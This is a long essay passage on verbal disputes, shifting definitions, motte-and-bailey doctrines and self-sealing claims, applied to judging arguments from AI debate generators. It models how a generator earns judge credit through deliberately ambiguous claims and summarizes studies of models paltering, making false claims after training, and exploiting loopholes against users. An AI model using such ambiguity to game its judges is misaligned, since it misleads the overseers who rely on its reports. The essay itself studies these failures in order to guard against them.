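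Whether a defender should narrow or widen a word's meaning depends on the word's place in the claim. A counterexample to "all A are B" is an A that is not B, so the defender can narrow "A" or widen "B". Flew's reader narrows "Scotsman", much as Delta's monster-barring narrows "polyhedron". The person who stretches "fun" makes it easier to count as having fun. The principle of alternate possibilities, that everyone responsible for an act could have done otherwise, has the same form. A defender confronted with Frankfurt's Jones can therefore say that Jones is not truly responsible, or that he could in some sense have done otherwise.

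In 1938, Charles Stevenson offered an explanation of why people go to such trouble to keep a word. *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, an entry from the French linguistics laboratory ICAR, quotes it in full. A familiar word often has a strong emotional meaning as well as a descriptive one. In what Stevenson called a persuasive definition, someone changes the descriptive meaning but not the emotional one, and so redirects people's attitudes, whether or not they intend to. *Persuasive Definition* (Aberdein, 1997) borrows an example from an Aldous Huxley novel, where a character mocks the brewers' idea of true temperance. The word still sounds like a virtue when it means a bottle of claret at every meal, followed by three double whiskies.

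Aberdein points out that this can happen outside ethics, wherever a word's associations influence an argument. Similarly, when readers already find a philosophical principle obvious, they may keep agreeing with the sentence after a defender has changed what it means.

### "Would have, had they chosen to"

A defender of the principle can say that Jones could have done otherwise because he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to. Suppose Black would prevent an unwelcome decision if he saw signs of one coming, but has no plan to interfere once Jones has decided. If Jones had somehow chosen differently, nothing would have stopped him from acting on his choice. In this sense he could have done otherwise, so his case is no longer a counterexample.

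G. E. Moore suggested this reading in 1912, before Frankfurt's critics used it, and it appealed to philosophers who wanted to reconcile free will with determinism. Even if earlier causes made it certain that you would stay home last night, it may still be true that you would have gone out if you had chosen to. Someone who meant this by "could" from the beginning has not changed the word's meaning.

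A judge can find out whether the defender did by asking them, before anyone mentions Jones, about a case Keith Lehrer described in 1968. A man is offered a bowl of red candy but has a pathological aversion to it, perhaps because it reminds him of drops of blood. He would take a piece if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it. Many people would say that he could not have taken one. If the defender agrees, they were not using "could" in Moore's sense.

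### Tests for verbal disputes

Philosophers have mostly looked for differences in meaning between two people. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* starts with William James's story of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them, always facing him. The man goes round the squirrel if that means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. People who disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two meanings.

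Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if the parties disagree about what some word means and their whole dispute arises from that. But people often cannot say what their words mean, so he proposes a test that does not require definitions. He calls it the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word and its undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of what they were disputing. A rough check is whether reasonable parties who settled this sentence, either way, would then agree about the original one.
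3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly real. If there is none, it was probably verbal.

People who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can usually still disagree without using the word "murderer", for example about what he did with a knife. It is much harder to find anything that people still dispute about Pluto once they stop using the word "planet", apart from how astronomers ought to use words.

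Chalmers has a special version for questions such as "What is freedom?", called the subscript gambit. Suppose one person says freedom is the ability to do what you want, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of your choices. We call these freedom₁ and freedom₂ and stop using "freedom" by itself. If the two people still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, they have a real dispute and can state it clearly. If they agree that freedom₁ gives people a watered-down kind of responsibility and that freedom₂ would be more valuable if we had it, they probably only disagreed about which one deserves the name "freedom".

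We can apply the same method to the dispute between Frankfurt and the defender who adopts Moore's reading. Let "could₁ have done otherwise" mean that the circumstances did not guarantee what the person did, and let "could₂ have done otherwise" mean that the person would have done otherwise had they chosen to. Both sides agree that Jones could₂ have done otherwise but could₁ not have, so their dispute about whether he "could" is verbal. If the defender also accepts that Jones is responsible, then both sides agree that a person can be responsible even if they could₁ not have done otherwise, which is what Frankfurt set out to show. The defender no longer holds the principle Frankfurt attacked, even though they still accept the sentence that used to express it.

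Chalmers also mentions merely verbal agreement, where people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. A judge who has could₁ in mind may reach this kind of agreement after hearing a good defense of the principle about could₂. Such agreement is more dangerous here than a verbal dispute, because people who seem to agree have little reason to ask each other what they mean.

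The philosopher Carrie Jenkins gives a more general account, in which a dispute is merely verbal if two people sincerely seem to disagree, do not disagree about the subject matter, and only appear to because they use some part of the language differently. Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, objects that she doesn't make clear what counts as the subject matter. In his example, two people argue about whether Bernie Sanders won "the election" with 79.6% or 69.8% of the vote. One is talking about the Alaskan primary and the other about the Hawaiian one, and both figures are right.

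Miller replaces the subject matter with the common ground, which is what everyone in a conversation accepts, believes that everyone else accepts, and so on. The pub dispute is merely verbal because both figures belong to the common ground, but the speakers do not realize which one the other is stating. Neither speaker in Miller's example has an unusual idea of what an election is. Similarly, a defender who has changed the subject may have changed only what a phrase such as "the election" or "ordinary circumstances" refers to, so a judge who checks only the major philosophical terms may miss the change.

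Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, proposes a test for whether a dispute is verbal. For each side, we imagine a community much like ours in which everyone talks as that side does. If each side would speak the truth in its own community's language, the dispute is verbal, and the only question left is which side speaks plain English. Hirsch gives the example of an acquaintance who insisted that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. If everyone in a community said this, we could suppose that they all keep making the same silly mistake about objects in front of their eyes, but it is more charitable and more plausible to suppose that their word "cup" covers glasses, so that what they say is true in their language.

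A charitable interpretation must also take into account which claims people would withdraw. Hirsch has a friend who believes that a ball thrown into the air lands much faster than it left the hand. A community that agreed with him would withdraw the claim after a few experiments, so we should not invent a meaning that makes it true. Likewise, someone who says that eighteen rows of seven coins make 146 coins has miscalculated, and would admit it after counting them.

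Whether people withdraw a claim when they meet a counterexample is also good evidence of whether its meaning has shifted. Before the second Sunday, Flew's reader would presumably have agreed that a sex offender from Aberdeen would prove him wrong. When he reads about one, he keeps his claim. Either he is being unreasonable or he now means something else by it. A charitable interpreter will prefer the second explanation. This creates a problem for judges, because the more stubborn the defender is, the harder such an interpreter will look for a meaning that makes the sentence true. A sentence that is true in the defender's new language may still be false in the language readers understood when they first accepted it.

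### Comparing a defender's claims before and after

Chalmers notes that people can also use elimination to clarify what a single person is claiming. To look for a definitional shift, a judge can treat the defender before the objection and the defender after it as two speakers:

1. Choose the word on which the defender's answer depends.
2. Have the defender restate the original claim without that word or its synonyms, preferably before they hear the objection.
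3. Have them restate the claim again after they have answered, with the same words banned.
4. Go through one list of cases with both restatements, and ask whether each case would count against each of them.

In the two-person test, people who still disagree after giving up a word have something real to argue about. But when one person's two restatements cover different cases, that person may no longer be defending their original claim.

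For the principle of alternate possibilities, we ban "could", "can", "able", "free" and "alternative". The two versions might then be:

- Before: a person is responsible for what they did only if the circumstances did not guarantee that they would do it.
- After: a person is responsible for what they did only if they would have done something else had they chosen to.

| Would it count against the claim if... | Before | After |
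|---|---|---|
| Jones were responsible, although Black would have prevented any other decision? | Yes | No |
| Jones were responsible, although Black would have let him decide otherwise and then stopped him from acting on it? | Yes | Yes |
| a guest were responsible for staying at a party, unaware that the only door had jammed? | Yes | Yes |
| Luther were responsible for refusing to recant, although his character guaranteed that he would refuse? | Yes | No |
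| people were responsible for what they do, although the past and the laws of nature fixed all of it? | Yes | No |
| a golfer were responsible for missing an easy putt that he was trying to hole, although nothing guaranteed the miss? | No | Yes |

The answers differ in four of the six rows, so the claim has changed although its wording has not. The defender has given up the first Jones case, Luther, and the implication that nobody is responsible if determinism is true. Reading "could" as a general ability would lose more, because it gives up the guest as well.

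In the second row, the critic replies by filling in Black's method, which Frankfurt didn't specify. Black waits until Jones has decided, then blocks the act if Jones has chosen differently. Jones would then have done the same thing whatever he chose, so his case counts against the new claim too. A critic who only repeated the first version of the story would miss this.

The golfer is J. L. Austin's example, which he used in the 1950s against readings of "could have" like Moore's. The golfer chose to hole the putt, tried, and missed, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had chosen to. But he may be right to kick himself, because he could have holed it. If we hold him responsible for missing, his case counts against the new version of the principle but not the old one. So the shift is not simply a retreat to a weaker claim, though the judge can tell the two versions apart without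 ranking them.

But a difference between the answers does not prove that the meaning has changed. In one of Chalmers's examples, Sue says something false that she believes. B first says that she lied, because he thinks every false statement is a lie, and then changes his mind after reflecting on what lying is. He may have had the same concept all along and applied it badly. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* points out that philosophers usually choose their words carefully, so anyone who calls their debates merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof. A judge should be similarly careful about accusing someone of a shift, and can start by asking the defender to explain the rows that changed. B can say that he was wrong about Sue, but a defender who says the same about Jones has to explain what was wrong with the earlier answer, other than that it was inconvenient.

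### Words that have no substitute

Elimination fails if a language has no other words for what is in dispute. Two people may disagree about whether mice are conscious but agree on everything they can say about mice without using "conscious", "experience" and similar words. Their dispute would look verbal by this test, but Chalmers thinks that it is real and that they have run out of words to express it. He calls these "bedrock disputes", and his other examples involve "ought" and "exist".

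He also suggests that, for some philosophers, disputes about free will rest on a bedrock concept of what a person could have done. If they are right, our first restatement is open to question, because "guarantee" may just be another way of saying "could not have been otherwise", or it may differ slightly from what the defender meant.

The judge can still test for a shift in meaning without removing the word, by comparing the defender's answers about cases before and after the objection. The judge can ask whether the guest could have left the party, whether Luther could have recanted, and whether the man could have taken the red candy. If the answers change, there is reason to suspect a shift, even though nobody can define "could". Chalmers thinks that few words are bedrock, so a judge should not let the defender refuse to restate a claim merely by saying that its key word is one of them.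 For instance, he denies that "physicalism" is bedrock, because once people agree about everything else they can say on the topic, he sees nothing left to dispute except the word.

An optimized generator can also shift the meaning of the paraphrase. Suppose it restates "could have done otherwise" as "would have, had they chosen to", and the critic brings up the man whose aversion to red candy keeps him from choosing it. The generator can reply that choosing, properly understood, includes overcoming any aversion, so a man who really chose the candy would not have had the aversion. Chalmers recommends repeating the method on any new word that causes trouble, which here means banning "chosen". But each round lets the generator pick new words whose meaning it can adjust later.

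Asking a model whether two paraphrases mean the same thing may not help much, because a paraphrase changes nearly all the wording, and DeepSeek V4 Flash missed most of the changes Kaliutau planted in reworded passages. A list of cases could help, as a checklist did in his experiment. Yes-or-no answers about Jones, Luther and the guest leave the generator less room to change a word's meaning than a paraphrase does, especially if it answers before seeing the objection and the judge keeps some cases hidden from it.

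### Changing the subject

Some changes of meaning are improvements. Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing vague everyday concepts with more exact ones, a process he called explication. Zoologists, for example, replaced the old concept of a fish, which included whales, with one that excludes them and supports more general statements about the animals it covers. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, and to be exact, fruitful and, as far as possible, simple.

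P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication could not solve philosophical problems about ordinary concepts. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. By the same reasoning, if a person wonders whether anyone is ever responsible for anything, a philosopher who introduces a new concept and calls it responsibility has changed the subject rather than answered the question.

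Philosophers who try to improve our concepts, a project now called conceptual engineering, have several replies. Herman Cappelen argues that people can stay on the same topic even when the exact meanings of their words change, because topics are broader than meanings. Sally Haslanger, as Chalmers explains her view, thinks words such as "race" and "gender" have a practical role, and that some meanings may fill it better than others, which is a reason to prefer them. Chalmers himself would ask what we want a concept of freedom to do instead of what freedom really is, and he expects different concepts to do different parts of the job.

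A judge can't use any of these replies to decide when a particular change is acceptable. Keith Burgess-Jackson proposed that a redefinition is legitimate if it settles only borderline cases and has a theory behind it. Aberdein answers that these conditions are too easy to satisfy, because anyone who proposes a new theory of what a word means can create the borderline cases that the theory settles. This is an even bigger problem with language models, which can produce a theory for almost any definition.

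Aberdein requires people who redefine a word to say so and give reasons, so that their opponents can recognize the new definition even if they reject it. He expects more justification when an argument depends on the definition than when the definition is only meant to provoke thought, like Gandhi's definition of victory, which requires that the defeated not hate the victor. The new meaning should also preserve some core of the old one. Followers of Copernicus changed the definition of "planet", but they could answer the charge of changing the subject by pointing at the planets. Nobody can point at the ability to do otherwise, so a defender who redefines it has to find some core meaning that both sides accept.

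One candidate is that people who could not have done otherwise have an excuse, as Kurt does when a bully forces him to steal a classmate's lunch. But if the bully only threatened him, Kurt could have done otherwise in Moore's sense, because he would have left the lunch alone had he chosen to. A defender may still adopt Moore's reading openly and argue for it, but will need another explanation for why we excuse Kurt.

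## Asserting a bold claim and defending a modest one

Someone defending a claim can change what a word means while a critic is listening and change it back afterward. The philosopher Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named this pattern after a medieval castle. The bailey is good land behind a ditch, where people want to live. The motte is a mound topped by a stone tower, which is dark and damp but very hard to capture. During a serious attack, the defenders retreat to the tower, and they return to the bailey when the attackers give up. In a motte-and-bailey doctrine, the bailey is a bold claim that people want to hold but can barely defend, and the motte is a modest claim that is easy to defend but that nobody much cares about.

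Someone who honestly retreats to a modest claim does not return to the bold one without a new argument. When Alice limits utilitarianism to finite cases, she gives up the general theory. If she argues a month later that utilitarianism tells us how to rank infinite futures, and still has no answer to Bob's objection, she is again asserting a theory she has not defended. She may return with a new argument for the general theory, because she would then be defending the claim she asserts.

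### Foucault on truth

One of Shackel's examples is Michel Foucault's claim that truth "is already power", which sounds like a startling discovery about what makes things true. But Foucault also says that by "truth" he means the ordered procedures by which a society produces, regulates and circulates statements. Shackel replaces "truth" with this definition throughout the passage, and the result is a set of believable and rather dull remarks about how social institutions are connected with power.

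A defender could reply that Foucault was proposing a theory of truth and not just redefining a word. Shackel takes the theory to be that a statement is true if and only if it is socially manufactured, and argues that this is absurd:

1. In Ptolemy's time, the belief that the Sun goes around the Earth was socially manufactured.
2. According to the theory, the belief was therefore true.
3. As the logician Alfred Tarski pointed out, any acceptable theory of truth must imply that "the Sun goes around the Earth" is true if and only if the Sun goes around the Earth.
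4. So in Ptolemy's time the Sun went around the Earth.

Foucault's remarks are therefore either dull or false, depending on how we read them. It is less clear that he switched between the readings, because he stated his definition in the same text and may have kept to it throughout. Shackel answers that Foucault would then have had no reason to use the word "truth".

In 2014 Shackel clarified that he had described a kind of doctrine (a body of claims), not a kind of fallacy (a bad argument). Such a doctrine doesn't have to depend on an ambiguous word, but it makes some fallacies easy to commit, especially offering arguments for the modest claim as if they supported the bold one. For example, a defender of the principle that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise might reply to Frankfurt that "could" refers to a general ability, and then conclude that nobody is responsible for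 anything if determinism is true. That conclusion follows only from the original principle, but the defender has argued only for the modest version.

The blogger Scott Alexander popularized the idea in the same year with *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, which describes people who make a bold claim, insist when challenged that they only meant something obvious, and return to the bold claim once the argument is over. In one example, sellers of a quack remedy promise that it will cure cancer. Faced with evidence that it doesn't, they say that patients need hope and that even a placebo can comfort people. When the critics have gone, they tell the next patient that it cures cancer. The sellers switch claims without changing the meaning of any word. Alexander thinks the trick works because people argue about vague topics, such as whether quackery is acceptable, when they should be arguing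 about whether this remedy cures cancer.

### One sentence with two readings

A generator can make the bold claim and the modest one in a single sentence, so it doesn't have to wait for the critic to leave. Suppose it writes of ten cases, "Cases of this kind have the feature." A reader can take this to mean that all ten have it, which carries ten bits of content, or that most do, which carries 1.4 bits.

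As before, each case has a 10% chance of being a counterexample, and the critic finds every one. The judge credits a surviving claim for its content and gives a refuted claim nothing. The judge uses the bold reading of the ambiguous sentence to assess its content. But when the critic produces an exception, the generator replies that it never said "all", and the judge accepts this. The critic can then win only by refuting the modest reading.

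| What the generator writes | Credit if it survives | Chance of surviving | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten have the feature | 10 bits | 35% | 3.5 bits |
| Most of them have it | 1.4 bits | 99.8% | 1.4 bits |
| Cases of this kind have it | 10 bits | 99.8% | almost 10 bits |

The judge need not always be this generous. If the judge credits the bold reading with probability q and the modest one otherwise, the ambiguous sentence earns on average

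0.998 × [10q + 1.4(1 − q)]

This is more than the plain bold claim scores when q is above about 0.24, so ambiguity is the best policy even if the judge is fooled only one time in four.

Best-of-n selection makes the problem worse. If all ten cases have the feature, a plain draft of the bold claim scores as well as the ambiguous one. If one to four of them lack it, every plain draft of the bold claim fails and the ambiguous draft wins. So an ambiguous draft has an advantage over a plain one when the bold claim is false. If one draft in twenty happens to be ambiguous, a set of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one.

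A generator can do all of this without intending to mislead. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) makes a similar point about how people talk about AI. It accepts that strategic ambiguity can help an audience understand, but argues that the ambiguity can become harmful when it gives some audiences a false impression that the speakers can later disavow. The criterion is whether this effect was foreseeable, not necessarily whether anyone intended it.

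Indirect evidence suggests that judges might credit the bold reading. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on how people train chatbots, argues that human raters reward confident, polished answers and mark down admissions of uncertainty. In the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, AI reviewers also preferred the confident versions of papers. Neither work tested sentences with two readings, so q is unknown, and it probably varies a lot with the subject and the judge.

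The generator's advantage disappears if the judge sticks to one reading. A judge who reads the sentence boldly both when giving credit and when hearing objections gives it 3.5 bits on average, the same as the plain bold claim, while one who reads it modestly both times gives it 1.4. It doesn't matter much which reading the judge uses, as long as the generator is held to it throughout, for instance by having to choose a reading before the critic speaks.

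### Who made the bold claim?

The charge of motte-and-bailey is easy to abuse and can itself become an immunizing stratagem. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about how to reason better, gives an invented example. A critic says that the forum teaches people to base all their thinking on explicit calculations. A member objects and links to articles that recommend using intuition and emotion as well. The critic answers that those articles are just the motte. The member could find a hundred more articles, and the critic could dismiss each in the same way.

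The post explains the difficulty with three groups. Group A makes only a sensible claim, group B makes only a crazy one, and group C makes the crazy claim but switches to the sensible one when challenged. An honest member of A who defends the movement will sound just like a member of C who has switched, and the critic can point to real examples of C. Sometimes different members of a movement also make the radical and moderate claims. For example, the youth organizations of Finnish political parties often say more radical things than the parties do, perhaps partly on purpose and partly because young people are more radical.

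Shackel does not think a division of labor excuses anyone. In his 2014 clarification he argued that, since his target is a doctrine, we can criticize everyone who declares allegiance to it, including those who assert the bold claim while relying on others to defend the modest one. This seems right about the doctrine, because nobody has given a good argument for the bold claim. But it doesn't show that any particular person has cheated, and a member of group A who has never relied on the bold claim doesn't have to defend it.

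One of Shackel's own examples illustrates the problem. He quotes the physicist Alan Sokal for the bold claim that no external world exists independently of human beings, and the literary theorist Stanley Fish for the modest claim that people construct only their accounts of the world. He treats the second claim as a retreat from the first. But Sokal opposed such views and wrote his article as a hoax to make fun of them. Other people may well have held the bold view sincerely, but these two quotations do not show anyone retreating from it to the modest one.

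Critics can also supply the bold reading by interpreting someone uncharitably. In *Commentary on Shackel*, a response to an earlier conference paper of Shackel's, the rhetoric scholar Harris (2003) called Shackel "just as guilty of avoiding a true fight" as the postmodernists. Jamal (2023) quotes this remark in a forum post, *The motte-and-bailey fallacy*, and takes Harris to mean that a critic may push a reasonable person into the bailey to defeat them there. That would be a straw man. Alexander credits a friend with pointing out that motte-and-bailey is the mirror image of what Alexander calls weak-manning, which is attacking the silliest real member of a group as if they spoke for everyone. Two people who know both terms can go on indefinitely accusing each other, one alleging motte-and-bailey and the other weak-manning.

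A fair accuser has to show that the same arguer asserted the bold claim in words a reasonable reader would take that way, defended only the modest one when challenged, and later relied on the bold one again without a new argument for it. A reader commenting on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* adds that the shift should occur within one work, or within works that the author means to be consistent.

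This switch is easier to establish for a generator than for a political movement, because the judge has the whole exchange. The generator may return to the bold claim in its closing paragraph, after the rebuttals. The judge can check whether the conclusion still follows from the claim that the generator defended against the critic.

Another comment suggests asking people to say publicly that the bold claim is false. Members of group A can do that easily. A person who will neither defend nor deny the claim may be keeping it for later, although some people are honestly undecided and can say so. People also slip between two claims without noticing, and one commenter reports doing this often in their own thinking. So when an arguer returns to the bold claim, a judge should give it no credit but should not assume that the arguer was dishonest.

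### Misleading wording in trained models

The best-known experiment on this kind of wording is *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which takes its central idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. Liang, Hu and colleagues looked for it in language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of the answers serve as the reward. Two of the types they counted fit the two-reading model, because readers are likely to believe more than the speaker could be made to defend. Weasel words are vague qualifiers, as in a claim that a product "may" improve results in "some" cases. Paltering is saying something literally true in order to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks.

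In the main test, a shopper could see only the prices of some products and had to ask an AI assistant about their features. The assistants were two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Another model labeled their answers. The researchers then estimated how much each type of wording changed the value shoppers got from their decisions, holding the other types fixed.

| Type of wording | Increase in frequency after training | Effect on shoppers before training | Effect after training |
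|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

After training, weasel words became more common but no longer did the harm they had done before. Paltering, which means making true statements that leave out what matters, became more common and almost twice as harmful. Vague vocabulary is therefore a poor warning sign compared with paltering. In another test, asking models to reason step by step before answering made it an even poorer sign, because most of them then used fewer weasel words but paltered more.

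The raters in this experiment rewarded satisfying answers, and no critic challenged those answers. The experiment therefore supports only the half of the two-reading model in which judges give credit for an impression. With nobody to object, the raters rewarded outright falsehoods too. When Llama-3-8b had information that a product lacked the feature the shopper wanted, it claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterward. On political questions, where almost any firm answer invites an objection, weasel words were the most common of the four types. GPT-4o-mini used them in 91% of its answers to bad-faith questions about conspiracy theories. We would expect these results if fear of objections encourages vagueness, but the evidence is only suggestive because the researchers did not vary the chance of an objection.

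The labels are also unreliable. Human raters barely agreed about what counted as bullshit (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), although the labeling model matched the majority's verdict 70% to 90% of the time. The increases were much smaller on the two other sets of questions, about 4% to 10%. All of these models are now old.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) summarizes *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) as finding that models may exploit ambiguity by deliberately misreading quantifiers, or the grouping of a logical statement, to serve their own goals over the user's. Those models were interpreting other people's words, but a generator that defends its own ambiguous sentence needs much the same skill.

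Newer models do much better in at least one setting where others can check their claims. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) had models write code to predict risks. In a child-welfare task, for example, one answer claimed to estimate the risk to a child if the agency decided not to investigate, but its code also trained the predictor on investigated cases. When the prompts supplied context about the task, 8.1% of answers from the first set of models made such misleading claims, compared with 0.15% from a set of frontier models. Without methodological guidance, the rates were 3.8% and 1.1%. The researchers could check each claim against the code, but the claims in a philosophical argument are much harder to check.

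In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception by language models and found only three that touch on true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. None makes such statements its main subject. All 50 test for false statements, and nine test for omissions. Misleading true statements are hard to test for because somebody has to judge what a reader would infer.

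Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, try to make that judgment piece by piece. One model splits the information that an answer should reflect into single facts and gives each a weight w from 1 to 3, according to how much the conclusion depends on it. Another scores the answer's treatment of each fact from 0 to 1 for omission, distortion, changing the subject and obscure wording. The average of these four scores is m, and the answer's overall score is

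Σ wm / Σ w

The method beat five others at detecting deceptive answers on two benchmarks. But because it averages, it penalizes pure ambiguity only lightly. An answer whose only fault is obscuring a decisive fact as badly as possible scores just 0.25 on that fact. Cai and colleagues also start from a list of facts the model was given. A judge of philosophical arguments seldom has such a list, but can still list the claims an arguer has made and check whether the defense covers all of them.

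## Claims that nothing is allowed to count against

A bold claim that an arguer keeps returning to without defending can at least be refuted, but some claims give a critic nothing to refute. *Theology & Falsification* (Flew, Hare and Mitchell, 1971), a symposium first held in 1950, discusses how a claim can end up this way.

Antony Flew began with a story adapted from John Wisdom. Two explorers find a jungle clearing full of flowers and weeds. One says a gardener must tend it, and the other disagrees. They keep watch and see nobody, so the believer suggests the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but nothing touches the wire and the dogs never bark. The believer decides that the gardener also has no body or scent and makes no sound. The skeptic asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one.

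Flew thought religious people did the same with the claim that God loves us as a father loves his children. When a child is dying of cancer, a human father does everything he can, while God does nothing that anyone can see. The believer then says that God's love is not merely human love. Each such qualification seems small, but Flew thought a thousand of them could kill a claim. To assert something is to deny its opposite, so a person who can't say what would make a claim false is no longer asserting anything. A claim that rules out nothing has no content by Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures.

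In *Reply to Flew*, R. M. Hare conceded that Flew was "completely victorious" on his own ground, then described a lunatic who believes that all university teachers want to murder him. His friends introduce him to the kindest ones they can find, and he takes the kindness as proof of their cunning. Hare called such an attitude a blik. He thought everyone has bliks, and that a sane person has a sane one about university teachers. Flew answered that a religion that makes no claims about a creator is not Christianity. *Flew, Hare and Mitchell*, a commentary on the symposium, adds that the lunatic's fault seems to be precisely that no evidence affects him. If so, his attitude is a poor model for reasonable belief.

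Basil Mitchell's story is harder to answer. In an occupied country, a partisan meets a stranger who says he secretly commands the resistance and asks the partisan to trust him whatever happens. Later the stranger sometimes helps the resistance and sometimes seems to hand its members to the police. The partisan keeps trusting him but admits that the apparent betrayals count against him. When friends ask what the stranger would have to do to change his mind, the partisan refuses to answer. Flew replied that we can excuse a human stranger, who may have to deceive the police, but an all-powerful God has no such difficulties. An excuse therefore has to fit the arguer's other beliefs.

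### Excuses added later and excuses built in

Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, develops a distinction that he and Johan Braeckman drew between two kinds of protection. An immunizing strategy is an argument that people add to defend a belief system but that does not come from the system itself. A defense mechanism is part of the system's own structure. Boudry describes five types of protection, any of which can take either form:

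- Believers keep the target moving. When Christ did not visibly return in 1873–74 as predicted, Jehovah's Witnesses said that he had returned invisibly.
- They infer a hidden cause only from its results. A water diviner told the magician James Randi that he left his failures out of his success rate because his powers were not working at those times.
- They treat contrary evidence as the work of conspirators. David Jacobs, a historian who believes that aliens abduct people, says the evidence is weak because the aliens implant false memories.
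- They change the rules of debate. Some alternative therapists say that every patient is unique, so no trial can compare treated patients with untreated ones.
- They use an escape clause that nobody mentioned at first. Parapsychologists, who study supposed psychic powers, have said that skeptical observers give off an influence that makes experiments fail.

Astrologers write vague horoscopes that fit many events. Boudry counts this as a strategy because nothing in astrology requires it. Sigmund Freud's answer to his critics was instead a mechanism, because it followed from his theory. He held that everyone represses forbidden wishes and resists learning about them, so objections to psychoanalysis were often a form of this resistance.

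It is often hard to tell whether a defense is part of a theory or an excuse made by its defenders. Parapsychologists may say, for example, that psychic powers are elusive by nature, which could be either. Adolf Grünbaum wanted to separate theories from their defenders' evasions, but Boudry asks who has the authority to say where a theory ends. Boudry also thinks believers can protect a theory in this way without planning to.

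A judge who compares drafts, as Popper's rule requires, can detect an excuse added after an objection, but not one that was there from the start. Best-of-n selection can pick a first draft that is already untestable, so the generator may never have to revise anything.

A missing date can protect a claim just as well. Admirers of Nostradamus can say that a failed prophecy has yet to come true. "There will be a great flood" could turn out true, but no number of years without one can refute it. If the prophet instead puts the chance at 10% a year, each year without a great flood counts against the claim, because twenty in a row would have only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰). A missing threshold also protects the claim, because the prophet can wait until a flood happens to decide how large it must be to count as great.

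Freud's reply has a further problem if he takes the objections as support. People object to false theories too, so an objection supports psychoanalysis only if people are more likely to object when it is true. Let T be the theory and D the event that critics disagree with it. Probability theory requires that

P(T) = P(D) × P(T | D) + P(not D) × P(T | not D)

Our present confidence in the theory is an average of what it would be if critics objected and what it would be if they didn't. A Freudian who becomes more confident when critics object must therefore become less confident when they don't, so objection and agreement can't both count as confirmation.

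### Is it fair to call a theory self-sealing?

Many philosophers and psychologists call conspiracy theories self-sealing because believers can attribute any contrary evidence to a cover-up. M. Giulia Napolitano defines a conspiracy theory as a conspiracy belief that no evidence could change. Philosophers known as particularists think the complaint is unfounded and that we should judge each theory on its own evidence.

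Real conspirators do hide evidence. Brian Keeley, whom critics of conspiracy theories often cite, pointed out that people who insisted strictly on falsifiability would have dismissed Watergate and Iran–Contra too early. Particularists also accuse the critics of using "self-sealing" in several senses. It may mean that believers resist contrary evidence to some extent, but scientists do too. It may also mean that believers could always find some excuse, but any theory can survive if its defenders change enough other assumptions. Self-sealing is a serious fault only if believers actually dismiss all contrary evidence, and the critics offer little more than anecdotes to show that most do. The complaint therefore resembles a motte-and-bailey, with total immunity to evidence as the bold claim and ordinary stubbornness as the modest one.

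Some evidence supports the particularists. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that short conversations with an AI about the evidence reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. The effect lasted, and it occurred even in people with deeply entrenched beliefs. This suggests that Napolitano's definition leaves out many of the beliefs that people ordinarily call conspiracy theories. It does not refute the definition, since she can say that anyone who changed their mind never held a conspiracy theory in her sense.

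Particularists add that an excuse usually makes a theory less likely, even if it makes the theory fit the evidence. Suppose we give a 10% chance to a theory that officials covered up a murder, and then a document turns up that supports the official account. If that account is true, there was a 50% chance of finding such a document. If the theory is true, somebody must have forged it, which we think had a 5% chance. The theory's probability is now

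(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.1%

But if these officials are known forgers, and the chance of a forgery was 40%, the theory's probability falls only to about 8%. The same excuse lowers the theory's probability to almost nothing in one case and only slightly in the other. For example, the doctor who wrote the notes on President Kennedy's autopsy burned his first draft, so it is not absurd to ask whether the surviving version is reliable.

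The particularists seem right that we can't reject a theory merely because its defenders could appeal to a cover-up. A judge can still check whether a particular arguer becomes less confident each time they have to suppose another forgery. An arguer whose confidence never drops has made the theory immune to evidence, whether or not it is about a conspiracy.

### The dispute over AI catastrophe

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs trained with anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours. They also argue that once such AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

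Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call this theory "functionally unfalsifiable". They founded the AI company Mechanize, and their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. They don't demand evidence from a superintelligence itself, since none existed.

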